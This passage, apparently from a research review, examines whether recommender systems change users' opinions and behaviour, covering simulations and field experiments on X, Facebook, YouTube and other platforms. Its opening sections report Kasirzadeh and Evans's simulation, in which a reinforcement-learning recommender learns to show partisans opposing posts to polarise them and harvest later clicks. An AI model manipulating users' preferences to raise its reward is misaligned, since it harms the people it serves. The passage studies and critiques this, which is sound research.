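In Dean and Morgenstern's model, the item with the highest immediate reward also does the most to secure later reward, so a system would gain little by planning. Planning matters when a recommendation reduces clicks now but increases them later. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, built a simulation of this trade-off and provided definitions for judging the result.

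Kasirzadeh and Evans start with a *causal influence diagram*, which uses squares for decisions, circles for the state of the world, diamonds for rewards, and arrows for what affects what. In the obvious diagram for a recommender, a recommendation changes the record of what the user has clicked, and that record determines the reward. This leaves out the user's interests, which they illustrate with two students, Alice and Bob, who have both clicked the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. Alice is therefore more likely to click on an article about national politics, even though their records are identical.

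The diagram therefore needs another circle, θ, for the preferences that the system cannot observe. An arrow runs from θ to the next record, because preferences affect clicks, and another runs from each recommendation to the later θ, because what people read can change their interests. A recommendation can now reach the reward by two routes:

recommendation → click record → reward

recommendation → hidden preference → later click record → later reward

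The designers want the system to use the upper route. The lower one makes *user tampering* possible.

Kasirzadeh and Evans call tampering *learnable* if the system can affect θ and some change in θ would raise its expected reward. This says nothing about what the system has in fact learned. They say that a system *exploits* tampering if its policy recommends something different, in at least one situation, from what the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations could not affect preferences. (They treat this as separate from tampering with the reward function, since the value of a click never changes.)

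The second definition is useful because it can be tested by training the system twice, once with users who can change and once with users who can't. It also covers behavior that isn't steering. Suppose a few stray right-wing posts have hardened a left-leaning reader's views. A myopic recommender trained on such readers would learn that left-wing posts do especially well with them after those posts, and might choose one where a recommender trained on users who can't change would have chosen a centrist post. Under the definition, this counts as exploiting tampering, although the recommender is only following a change that has already happened.

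### Thirty recommendations

In the simulation, a recommender makes 30 recommendations to one reader, each time choosing a post from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. A click earns 1 point. The discount factor is 0.999, so later clicks count almost in full. There are five types of reader, with these starting probabilities of a click:

| Reader | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
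|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Whenever a left-wing reader sees a right-wing post, Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation multiplies that reader's probability of clicking left-wing posts by a random factor that averages more than 1. It does the same to a right-wing reader's probability of clicking right-wing posts after they see a left-wing one, while centrists do not change. Kasirzadeh and Evans cap the probability at 0.75, a figure they admit is arbitrary, to prevent readers from becoming so partisan that they click on everything from their own side.

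The recommender has no access to these probabilities, only to six counts, which are the number of posts it has shown from each source and the number of clicks on each. It learns by tabular Q-learning, which keeps a separate value estimate for every combination of counts and choice. Large platforms would need a neural network, but the simpler method provably converges on the best policy. So if the recommender did not tamper, the reason would be that tampering did not increase its reward, rather than that training had failed to find it.

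With left-wing readers, the trained recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session showing centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed the type of reader. It then switched mainly to right-wing posts, which earned few clicks but made the reader want left-wing posts more. In the second half it showed mostly left-wing posts, which the reader was now more likely to click. It did the reverse with right-wing readers. Centrists could not be polarised by any post, so it showed them what they already liked.

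This selectiveness is the best evidence that the recommender had learned to polarise for reward. It showed opposed posts only to readers they would affect, even among types of reader absent from training. Kasirzadeh and Evans did not train the comparison system that their definition calls for, but it is hard to see why a system that could not change its readers would show right-wing posts to someone it had found to prefer left-wing ones.

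Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the trained policy with two others. One recommended posts at random throughout. The other recommended at random for the first ten posts and then, much like a simple bandit, stuck with whichever source had the highest click rate so far. This second policy earned about as many clicks as the trained one, so training gained little over a rule that takes a few lines of code. They find it worrying that training kept producing the polarising policy over several repetitions, although a safer one would have done nearly as well.

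Both of these simpler policies also affect readers. Ten random posts include three or four from the opposing side on average, and thirty include ten. A quarter of a session is seven or eight posts, so the random recommender probably showed partisans at least as much opposed content as the one that had learned to polarise them. If it were judged only by its effect on readers, it would seem to polarise them just as much.

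### If opposed posts do not polarise

The researchers built the polarising effect into the simulation by hand, and the learned strategy depends on its size. For a strong-left reader whom the system has already identified, thirty left-wing posts would earn 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. If each right-wing post, with a 0.1 chance of a click, multiplies the reader's chance of clicking a left-wing post by 1.1, seven of them raise that chance to the 0.75 cap. The session then earns 7 × 0.1 + 23 × 0.75 = 17.95 clicks. With a multiplier of 1.02, even one right-wing post loses more clicks than it gains. The break-even multiplier is about 1.026.

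Kasirzadeh and Evans took the effect from a field experiment by the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues, *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (2018). The researchers paid American Twitter users to spend a month following a bot that shared messages from the opposing political side. Republicans became substantially more conservative. Democrats moved slightly to the left, but the change was not statistically significant. The simulation applies the effect to both groups, although the experiment clearly supports it only for Republicans.

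A later field experiment suggests the opposite. In *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (2021), Ro'ee Levy randomly offered Facebook users subscriptions to liberal or conservative news outlets. News from the opposing side made people less hostile to the other party but had no detectable effect on their political opinions. The offers also shifted people's visits to news sites toward the outlets they had been offered. This last result is the most relevant to a simulation about clicks, and it suggests that showing partisans opposing posts could make them more willing to click on the other side's stories. If so, showing them these posts would not help the recommender in the way the simulation assumes.

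Even if opposed posts do polarise readers, showing them first helps a recommender only if posts from the reader's own side polarise less. In Dean and Morgenstern's rule, both polarise equally. If q stands for a left-wing post and −q for a right-wing one, replacing q with −q in the update introduces two minus signs that cancel, so either post moves a left-leaning reader to the left by the same amount. A long-horizon recommender would therefore show this reader left-wing posts from the start, since they get more clicks. A myopic recommender would do the same, so an observer couldn't tell the two apart by their behaviour.

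Whether exploration helps depends on the rule for how simulated users' interests change. In Jiang and colleagues' model, exploration slows the drift, at least when there is a lot of it, because it interrupts the repetition that strengthens an interest. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's model, random posts expose partisans to opposing content, which hardens their views.

### Newer simulations and their users

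In *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2025), Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath of the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay agree with Jiang on exploration. They analyse a contextual bandit that, like LinUCB, treats tastes as fixed, and pair it with users whose tastes move towards whatever it recommends. Under some conditions the bandit still learns what the population likes, but versions that explore less and rely more on their current estimates can polarise users. They note that researchers can take the rule for how users' tastes change from psychology or from the study of how opinions spread, or estimate it from data, as Carroll and colleagues did in 2022.

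Two studies from overlapping teams in Pisa and Paris show how easily conclusions about whether recommenders narrow people's choices can change. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) simulated shoppers using Amazon purchase histories and periodically retrained the recommenders on the simulated purchases. They found that this feedback loop made each shopper's purchases more varied, while total demand became concentrated on a few products.

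*The Diversity Paradox revisited* extended the simulation to music from Last.fm and followed it month by month for two years. At the end, people who often accepted recommendations generally had more varied consumption than people who rarely did, especially in music. But within every run, each person's consumption became steadily less varied. The researchers conclude that the apparent gain came from comparing end points, and that the feedback loop narrows what individuals consume.

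The experiment does not fully support the second half of that conclusion. Variety fell at every adoption rate tested, including zero, where nobody takes anything from the recommender, so recommendations cannot have caused the decline at that rate. The rule for users' own choices is a more likely cause, because 40% of the options it offers them are their past favourites, another 40% are popular with everyone, and only 20% are new to them.

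The measure of variety is the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality, applied to how often a person consumed each item in their history. It ignores the number of items, so someone who buys two products equally often scores the same as someone who buys twenty equally often. With one recommender on Last.fm, the apparent gain in variety came from people spreading their listening more evenly over artists they already played. The same recommender concentrated total demand on Amazon, raising the Gini coefficient from 0.71 when nobody followed its suggestions to 0.95 when everybody did, but changed concentration only mildly on Last.fm.

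Other researchers simulate users with language models instead of equations. *SimUSER* (2025) describes a test in which 50 such agents scrolled through a film site that recommended only action and horror. They rated 500 randomly chosen films after 5, 20 and 50 pages. Their ratings of action and horror films tended to rise, particularly after 20 pages, while very different genres tended to get lower ratings. No equation specified this drift, but the language model may have picked up the idea that familiarity breeds liking from human writing, and *SimUSER* calls for further validation. A good start would be to compare the agents' ratings with those of people who had scrolled through the same 50 pages.

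*Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (2025) defines the user's character in the prompt. One version tells simulated users to watch a few things outside their tastes, and another tells them to rely heavily on the recommender and start with its top-ranked items. These instructions serve the same purpose as δ, γ and η in the equations, and are chosen just as freely.

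## Do recommendation feeds change people's opinions?

The simulations above assume a rule for how recommendations change people. Field experiments can test whether such changes happen by randomly assigning similar people to different feeds and then surveying them all. Turning on X's algorithm in 2023 shifted some users' political opinions to the right, whereas turning off Facebook's and Instagram's in 2020 had no detectable effect on opinions. Differences in what the experiments changed and measured explain much of the apparent conflict between these results.

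### Turning X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X's users could choose between its algorithmic For You feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this choice to run an experiment without X's help. They recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each one to a feed, and paid them a few dollars to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey, and about 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

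Since 76% of the participants already used the algorithmic feed, the study amounts to two experiments. Of the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, about half switched the algorithm on. Of the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed, about half switched it off. At the end, the four groups looked like this:

| | Chronological throughout | Switched algorithm on | Algorithmic throughout | Switched algorithm off |
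|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority given to Republican issues | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Thought the investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Unfavourable to Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account on X | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

The first column differs from the others. After seven weeks, people who had switched the algorithm on gave much the same answers as its long-standing users, and so, still, did people who had switched it off. However, only the comparisons within each pair of columns are randomized, because people had chosen their original feed themselves.

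Switching the algorithm on raised the priority given to Republican issues, such as inflation, immigration and crime, by 4.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.7). It raised the share who found the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable by 5.5 points (0.8 to 10.2) and the share who viewed Zelensky unfavourably by 7.4 points (1.8 to 13.0). Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index, which moved 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction (0.04 to 0.21). That shift would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. The intervals are wide, so the true effects could be barely noticeable or nearly twice the estimates.

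Party loyalty did not change, with an estimated effect of −0.004 standard deviations on a measure that combined self-reported partisanship with *affective polarization*, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one. There was no significant effect on well-being either. The change in opinions seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed, but the sample is too small to be sure about that difference.

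Switching the algorithm off moved the combined index by only 0.017 standard deviations, towards conservative views. The study had enough participants to rule out a reversal as large as the 0.12 shift that came from switching the algorithm on, since the published figures imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06 for switching it off.

### Accounts that outlast the algorithm

The researchers asked participants to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. Liberal posts were more common in both, but their share barely differed (33.0% against 32.0%). The largest political difference was in the sources of posts. News organizations supplied 26.7% of posts in the chronological feed and only 11.3% in the algorithmic one, while the share from political activists rose from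 21.5% to 27.3%. Any of these differences could have changed opinions, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

Gauthier and colleagues think switching the algorithm off did so little because people kept following accounts they had found through it. The algorithm introduces people to conservative activists, some users follow them, and the activists' posts then keep appearing in the chronological feed. Among participants who shared their account names, switching the algorithm on made people 3.7 points more likely to follow a conservative account (0.5 to 7.0), and switching it off did not lead people to unfollow any. In a purely chronological feed, posts by conservative accounts would have taken up 9 points more of the feed (2.6 to 15.5) for people who had spent the seven weeks on the algorithm than for those who had not.

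This is plausible, and the extra posts in the chronological feed are good evidence that one period of exposure can change what a person sees later. But the researchers did not randomize whom people followed. By their classification, only about a tenth of the algorithm's long-standing users followed a conservative account, so something else probably helps the opinions last. People may keep an opinion after they stop seeing the posts that prompted it.

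The users who had chosen the chronological feed were also older, more likely to be white and college-educated, and more interested in hard news than the other starting group. Reweighting the data to adjust for these differences changed the results little. But reweighting could not adjust for traits the survey did not record, such as a wish to control what one sees. People who want that control might react differently to an algorithm they hadn't asked for.

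### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

Meta let outside academics run several experiments on its platforms around the 2020 US presidential election. The academics took no money from Meta, and it could not block publication. Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed to evaluate the collaboration, praised the studies as rigorous but concluded that Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence, according to Iyer (2023), *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

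The experiment most similar to the one on X is reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023). Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one for three months. According to Iyer's summary of the results, these users spent far less time on both platforms. On Facebook, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while uncivil posts fell by almost half. Yet users on the two feeds did not differ significantly in affective polarization, how far apart they stood on issues, what they knew about the election or whether they voted.

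Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the echo chamber idea more directly. In a sample of 23,377 Facebook users, they ranked all posts from friends, pages and groups that shared a treated user's politics lower in that user's feed. Such posts fell from 53.7% of the feed to 36.2%. Posts from the other side rose from 20.7% to 27.9%, and posts from sources with no clear leaning made up the rest of the difference.

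None of the eight attitude measures that Nyhan and colleagues had chosen in advance, which included affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims, changed significantly. They could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each measure, and seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 of zero. For ethical reasons, they reduced like-minded content rather than increasing it, and they warn that an increase might polarize people more than a decrease depolarizes them.

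Another Meta experiment removed all reshared posts from the feeds of a random subset of about 23,000 Facebook users for three months. That greatly reduced the political news they saw, but the researchers again found no change in polarization or political attitudes, according to Princeton SPIA (2023).

The latest study from the project is *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers removed posts by sources that repeatedly published misinformation from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 volunteers. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) reports that exposure to such posts in those feeds fell by about 70% and that none of ten outcomes changed on either platform. But most people had seen very little of this material to begin with. On Facebook, the treatment removed about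 three of the 250 posts a participant saw each day. For the most exposed 2.5% of Facebook users, however, untrustworthy sources supplied about 60% of the political and social content they got from pages and groups. The researchers also found no effect on heavy consumers, but that estimate is less precise.

All of these experiments overlapped with temporary emergency changes that Facebook made to its news feed after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, object that Guess and colleagues did not account for these changes. UTS counts 63 emergency measures and cites an estimate that they cut untrustworthy content in ordinary feeds by around 24%. So for part of the experiment, the control group's algorithm showed less untrustworthy content than usual. This matters most for the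 comparison of misinformation in the two feeds, but the null result on attitudes also applies partly to an algorithm that Facebook ran only briefly.

### Half an hour of YouTube

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site that looked like YouTube, where they controlled the recommendations but participants still chose what to watch. The site used real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage. Each participant began with one video and then chose the next from four recommendations, which the researchers had adapted from YouTube's own. On the slanted version of the site, three of the four took the same side as the video just watched, while on the balanced version two took each side. Participants answered questions about their views a week before the session and again after it.

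Three of the four experiments used this design to test for filter bubbles. The fourth tested for *rabbit holes*, in which recommendations grow more extreme as a person keeps watching. It assigned people to a fixed sequence of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. Altogether, 8,883 people took part and saw more than 130,000 manipulated recommendations.

The slanted recommendations changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but they had no consistent effect on opinions. The first video did affect the attitudes of ideological moderates, which shows that the surveys could detect at least some persuasion and makes the null result more informative.

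The difference between the two versions was smaller than it sounds. Someone who clicked at random would watch, on average, only about half a video more from the opening video's side on the slanted site than on the balanced one. Sessions lasted 15 to 30 minutes. The researchers had fixed the network of recommendations beforehand, so, unlike on a live platform, no model was learning from the viewer's choices.

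Liu, Hu and colleagues argue that the burden of proof has now shifted to people who claim that algorithms polarize their users. That seems fair for the claim that a few slanted recommendations radicalize large numbers of viewers. It is less fair for claims about slow change over months or years, or about change in a small group of susceptible viewers, and the researchers say they can't rule out either. They add that their results show practical limits on how small an effect academic experiments can detect.

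### Moving hostile posts up and down

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, left X's algorithm running but reranked hostile political posts in its output. *Science* published the study in November 2025 under the title *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their For You feed each time they opened it. A language model checked every political post for eight signs of hostility, including animosity towards the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four signs counted as hostile.

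The study ran for ten days in July and August 2024. The extension changed nothing for the first three days, then altered feeds in two separate experiments. In one, with 727 people, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed for half of the participants. In the other, with 529 people, it inserted hostile posts that suited the participant's own politics, again for half. Everyone rated the opposing party's supporters from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm) before the experiment and the day after it ended.

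People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other side than their control group did (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues calculate that each change equals about three years of the long-run rise in partisan animosity in America. The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans. 74% of participants said they had not noticed the extension affecting their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

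Both intervals come close to zero. The researchers had planned for a 95% chance of detecting effects of 2 to 2.5 degrees, but the width of the published intervals implies a chance only slightly above 50%. Significant results from studies with so little power tend to overstate the effect. But chance alone doesn't easily explain why two experiments on different people moved feelings in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted. Short surveys inside the feed gave similar results, at 3.24 degrees warmer and 2.56 degrees colder.

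Participants also reported their emotions in the in-feed surveys. Anger rose by about 5 points out of 100 when they saw more hostile posts and fell by about 5 when they saw fewer, and sadness changed by about 4 points. These effects had disappeared by the final survey. The researchers did not follow up to measure how long the change in feelings towards the other party lasted.

### Why the results differ

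In both the X and Meta experiments, people who switched from an algorithmic feed to a chronological one showed no detectable change in political attitudes on any of the three platforms. The new result on X came from people who switched from a chronological feed to an algorithmic one, which Guess and colleagues did not test. Most of their participants had presumably used the algorithm for years, so their null result doesn't rule out earlier effects that persisted through a few months without it.

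Gauthier and colleagues' explanation about followed accounts fits that experiment well, because a chronological feed leaves those accounts in place, but it doesn't fit Nyhan and colleagues' experiment, which pushed down posts from friends, pages and groups that users had chosen. Nyhan and colleagues also found no sign that the effect varied with how long someone had been on Facebook. If earlier exposure were the whole explanation, newer members might have reacted differently, though even they had probably had time to form habits.

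Differences between the platforms are a better explanation for that null result. About half of the posts in the X feeds were political. On Facebook, political content made up only 6.9% of what the median user saw, so downranking like-minded sources mostly reduced the number of nonpolitical posts users saw from people with similar politics. The two figures come from different classifiers, but the gap is too large to be explained by that alone. Nyhan and colleagues also note that social media feeds mostly showed posts from accounts users already followed. If so, Facebook's algorithm in 2020 had less opportunity than X's to show people posts from activists they had never heard of.

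The choice of survey questions also matters. The Meta studies mainly measured polarization, meaning movement towards one's own side, while Gauthier and colleagues measured movement to the right. If everyone moved equally far to the right, Republicans would become more consistent with their party's views and Democrats less so, and the average change in polarization could be zero. Such a measure would still have picked up some of the X effect, because that effect seems to have come largely from people who were not Democrats.

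Piccardi and colleagues found that removing hostile posts warmed people's feelings by about as much as adding them cooled them, which suggests that adding content is not the only change that has an effect. The amount and type of content probably explain why they found an effect on affective polarization when the Meta studies did not. Hostile posts had made up about a tenth of what their participants saw, and the extension cut exposure by 91%. In Nyhan and colleagues' experiment, uncivil posts fell only from 3.15% of the feed to 2.81%. Facebook's chronological feed almost halved uncivil content, but this probably removed only one or two posts in a hundred. Switching X's algorithm on or off also left affective polarization unchanged, perhaps because the switch altered many things slightly and was not aimed at hostility.

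Duration alone does not explain why the results differ. The reranking experiment lasted a week and had an effect, while the Meta experiments lasted three months and did not. Still, half an hour on an imitation of YouTube is a very weak test of what years of recommendations might do. Statistical power does not fully explain the differences either. Nyhan and colleagues had the most precise estimates and found no effect, so a larger sample would not have revealed one of any practical size. Power is a more serious limit for the smaller studies and for subgroups, such as Democrats on X or the heaviest consumers of misinformation.

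Experiments that pay people to leave a platform offer a partial check, because they remove the followed accounts along with the algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues point out that leaving Facebook reduced political polarization in a 2018 experiment. In the Meta project's 2020 version, people who left reported fewer net votes for Trump, but the difference missed the researchers' preset threshold for significance. Both results are consistent with followed accounts accounting for some of a platform's influence. But leaving also frees up time and cuts people off from their friends' posts, so these experiments are weak evidence about the algorithm.

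### Influence without a known aim

Comparing an algorithmic feed with a chronological one measures the algorithmic feed's influence only relative to the chronological feed, which also influences people. The comparison doesn't show why the algorithm selected particular posts. X's feed could have moved people to the right because conservative activists wrote posts that got a lot of replies. Staff could also have adjusted the ranking by hand, and Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the effects may depend on the preferences of the platform's owner. A third possibility is that the system learned user tampering. The survey answers could have been the same in all three cases.

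Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, favours the first explanation. In comments to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), he suggested that changes in attitude may be a by-product of ranking by engagement. The posts the algorithm chose had received nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, which fits his view. A system that predicts only immediate clicks would also choose popular posts.

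Switching on X's algorithm also increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations (0.03 to 0.25). A feed full of popular posts would raise engagement even if nobody changed their mind, so this increase does not show that changing opinions brought more engagement. Piccardi and colleagues come closest to measuring whether it does. Their extension changed how people felt about the other party without significantly changing how often they liked or reposted posts or how long they spent on X. There is therefore no sign that colder feelings increased engagement, though the study could easily have missed a small increase.

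These experiments also cover only half of the feedback loop, the effect of a trained system on people. They don't measure how those people's reactions then change the system, because a few thousand participants among millions of users have almost no effect on the model's training. Effects that spread between users are also hard to detect. As Iyer notes, people whom Guess and colleagues moved to a chronological feed still read posts from friends whose own feeds were algorithmic. If the algorithm had changed what those friends talked about, the change would have affected both groups, and the comparison would have missed it.

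Researchers could test whether a ranker has learned to change users' opinions by giving one group a ranker that optimizes for immediate reward and another group one that optimizes for long-term reward, then surveying both groups about their opinions. YouTube compared two such rankers for three weeks, but it measured engagement rather than opinion.

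## Do recommenders change the behaviour that supplies their reward?

Platforms mostly train their feeds on clicks, plays and viewing time, so a change in someone's opinions affects the learner's reward only if it alters that behaviour. Several field experiments have measured later behaviour directly and show that changing what people see can change how much they use a platform, in one case for weeks afterwards. None shows that a recommender learned to cause such a change.

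### A bedtime reminder that kept people up

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, analyse a campaign that ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022 on one of China's largest short-video platforms. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips, mostly under thirty seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking scores of these clips for a randomly chosen 10% of its users:

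score = f(user, video, context) + b

The platform has not disclosed the size of the boost, b. It switched the boost off for each user as soon as one clip appeared in their feed. Luo and colleagues then compared 100,000 treated users with 100,000 others, all active on the first day.

The treated group spent 14.75% more time on the app in the small hours during the campaign, and 2.18% more time on it overall. Only 18.5% of treated users received a clip (2.3% of the control group did too, through the ordinary ranking), so the effect on people who saw one must have been much larger. Luo and colleagues estimate that, among users who got a clip only because of the boost, overall use rose by 13.5% and use in the small hours by 93%, a remarkable effect for one video in a feed of about 400 a day.

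Late-night use was 6.9% above the control group's one week after the boost ended and 3.6% above it after eight weeks. The 95% interval for the eight-week figure is roughly 1.8% to 5.4%, based on the published standard errors. Overall use stayed about 0.8% to 1% higher for six weeks and then became statistically indistinguishable from the control group's.

The clips had no detectable effect on people who stayed off the app at night during the campaign, as one would expect. Among people who had not used it at night in the week before, late-night use was about 2% lower in the treated group, a difference that was only marginally significant. The reminder may have worked as intended on a few of them.

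### Better guesses, changed readers or fewer readers

Extra viewing does not necessarily mean that anybody's tastes have changed. Suppose that a news page has 600 keen readers and 600 casual ones, and shows each of them one story a day. It picks a topic that suits the reader 60% of the time. Keen readers click on 30% of the stories that suit them, casual readers click on 10%, and everyone clicks on 5% of the rest. The page's overall click rate is 14%. Some months later it is 17%, and any of these changes could be the reason:

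- Better prediction: the page now picks a suitable topic 80% of the time.
- Changed readers: keen readers now click on 35% of suitable stories and casual readers on 15%.
- Changed mix: 400 of the casual readers have left.

The last column of the table shows what would happen if the page chose stories at random and half of them suited the reader.

| | Click rate on the page's picks | Clicks per day | Click rate on random stories |
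|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 14% | 168 | 12.5% |
| Better prediction | 17% | 204 | 12.5% |
| Changed readers | 17% | 204 | 15% |
| Changed mix | 17% | 136 | 15% |

Showing random stories tests whether better prediction is responsible for a change in clicks, because random selection does not use the predictions. This test alone cannot show whether individual readers changed or the mix of readers did. To find out, a researcher has to follow the original 1,200 people, including those who left. Their daily clicks on random stories would rise from 150 to 180 if the readers had changed, and fall to 120 if the casual readers had left. The researcher also needs a randomly assigned control group, since outside events could raise clicks too.

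The Chinese experiment had a control group and followed a fixed set of users, so a change in the mix of users cannot explain its results. But the feed was personalized throughout, so the results could come from better prediction or from changes in the users themselves. The same two explanations are possible for Facebook's test of showing fewer borderline videos.

### Did the users change, or the feed?

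Luo and colleagues favour better prediction as the explanation. They argue that the platform had been showing some people too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. The boost forced the system to explore, and it used the resulting data to choose later videos.

In their model, the feed might not change without a campaign because the system ignores small revisions to its estimate of someone's interests. Suppose someone's true interest in a category is 0.9, the system's estimate is 0.5, and the system ignores any revision smaller than 0.1. Ordinary feedback that closes a tenth of the gap would raise the estimate by 0.04, so the feed would stay the same. A campaign that produced enough feedback to close half the gap would raise the estimate to 0.7, and the feed would change.

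To test this account, the researchers split viewing into two parts:

videos played = videos recommended × share of recommended videos that people play

The mix of recommended videos did change. In the eight weeks after the campaign, games made up about 4.1% of the videos in the treated group's feed, compared with about 3.9% in the control group's, a relative increase of 3.9%. In the same relative terms, anime gained 2.5%, while music lost 1% and cars lost 1.8%. The categories that gained most were generally those already common in the feeds of celebrity fans.

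People also became more likely to play what the system recommended in almost all categories, but this improvement did not follow the same pattern. Luo and colleagues reason that if the clips had worked like adverts for celebrity content, people should have become especially keen on related videos. They attribute the general improvement to better choices within each category. Time spent on live streams, which the boosted ranking did not control, stayed the same. This counts against the idea that the celebrities had simply made people fonder of the app.

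These checks make a pure advertising effect less likely, but they do not rule out a change in users' tastes. A recommender responds to a new taste as readily as to an existing one it has just detected. If the clips had made someone fonder of games and the system had responded by recommending more of them, games would have taken up more of the feed and the person would have played about the same share of them as before. That is roughly the pattern in the data. Celebrity entertainment gained only 0.6% after the campaign, far less than games, which is odd if an unmet demand for celebrities drove the change.

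Luo and colleagues report that the share of celebrity videos rose most for people who had previously seen a moderate number of them, as their model predicts. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because none of the differences between groups with different prior exposure was statistically significant.

Luo and colleagues had no access to the recommender's parameters and inferred from its output that it had updated. Both groups used the same platform, so any change to the weights that all users share would have reached the control group too. The lasting difference between the groups must therefore come from something specific to each user, such as an embedding or a viewing history. A model with frozen weights could produce this difference if its inputs changed. The researchers recognize that learning shared between the groups would shrink the measured difference, so they treat their estimates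 as lower bounds.

The experiment still shows a complete feedback loop on a real platform. A small change in the feed altered people's behaviour, their later feeds differed, and use stayed higher for weeks. However, the platform's staff chose the boost, and it had the opposite of the effect they intended, so the experiment cannot show that the recommender had learned to look for such changes.

### How Google isolated what its users had learned

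If Google shows more adverts on a search page, people click on more of them at first, but they may gradually learn to ignore them. *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015) defines *ads blindness* as a fall in people's underlying tendency to click on adverts, and *ads sightedness* as a rise. These effects are small, and seasonal changes or software updates can easily hide them.

*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how to measure the effect of past adverts on users' clicking by ending each experiment with the same treatment for everyone. One group gets the usual adverts for about three months while another gets, say, more of them. Then both groups get the usual adverts. If, for example, the first group now clicks on 3.0% of adverts and the second on 2.8%, the gap must come from what the second group experienced earlier, because the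 adverts no longer differ. A similar comparison before the experiment checks that the groups started out alike.

This final period, called a *post-period*, gives no results until the treatment is over. To follow users' learning as it happened, the team added a second experiment that showed the new adverts to a fresh random set of users each day, drawn from a large pool that almost always got the usual adverts. Each day, Google could compare people who had seen the new adverts for months with people who were seeing them almost for the first time. Both groups saw the same kind of page, so again only their past experience differed.

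In ten tests of changes to the number and ranking of adverts, people's willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level. That level differed between tests, but the learning rate was the same. The quality of the adverts people had seen or clicked on, including the pages they linked to, drove the change. Good adverts made people more willing to click on later ones, and poor adverts made them less willing.

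As a result, Google changed its advert-ranking formula in 2011 to count the long-term effect of showing each advert, which gave more weight to whether people were satisfied after clicking. It also cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this reduction was good for both users and the business, although a short A/B test might have favoured more adverts.

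This is much clearer evidence that users changed than the sleep campaign provides. Google also deliberately added its influence on later clicks to what its system optimized. That influence was fairly benign, since Google could get more future clicks by showing better adverts. The team's analysts found the effect and wrote it into the formula, so the ranking system did not have to discover it.

Measuring user learning has since become more routine. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a quick test, used in many Microsoft experiments, that measures time for each user from their first exposure to the change. If the test finds significant learning, its designers usually recommend running the experiment longer so the effect can stabilize.

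A post-period would be harder to arrange for a personalized video feed. Even if both groups returned to the same algorithm, it would show them different videos because their histories differ. Both groups would need a feed that ignored their histories.

### Podcasts on Spotify

An experiment at Spotify found a strong immediate effect that soon faded. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) studied 852,937 subscribers in 17 countries who had never played or followed a podcast on the service. For two weeks in spring 2019, all of them had a shelf of ten podcasts near the top of the Home page. The treated group got podcasts that a neural network had chosen from their music listening. The control group got podcasts popular with people of the same age, gender and country.

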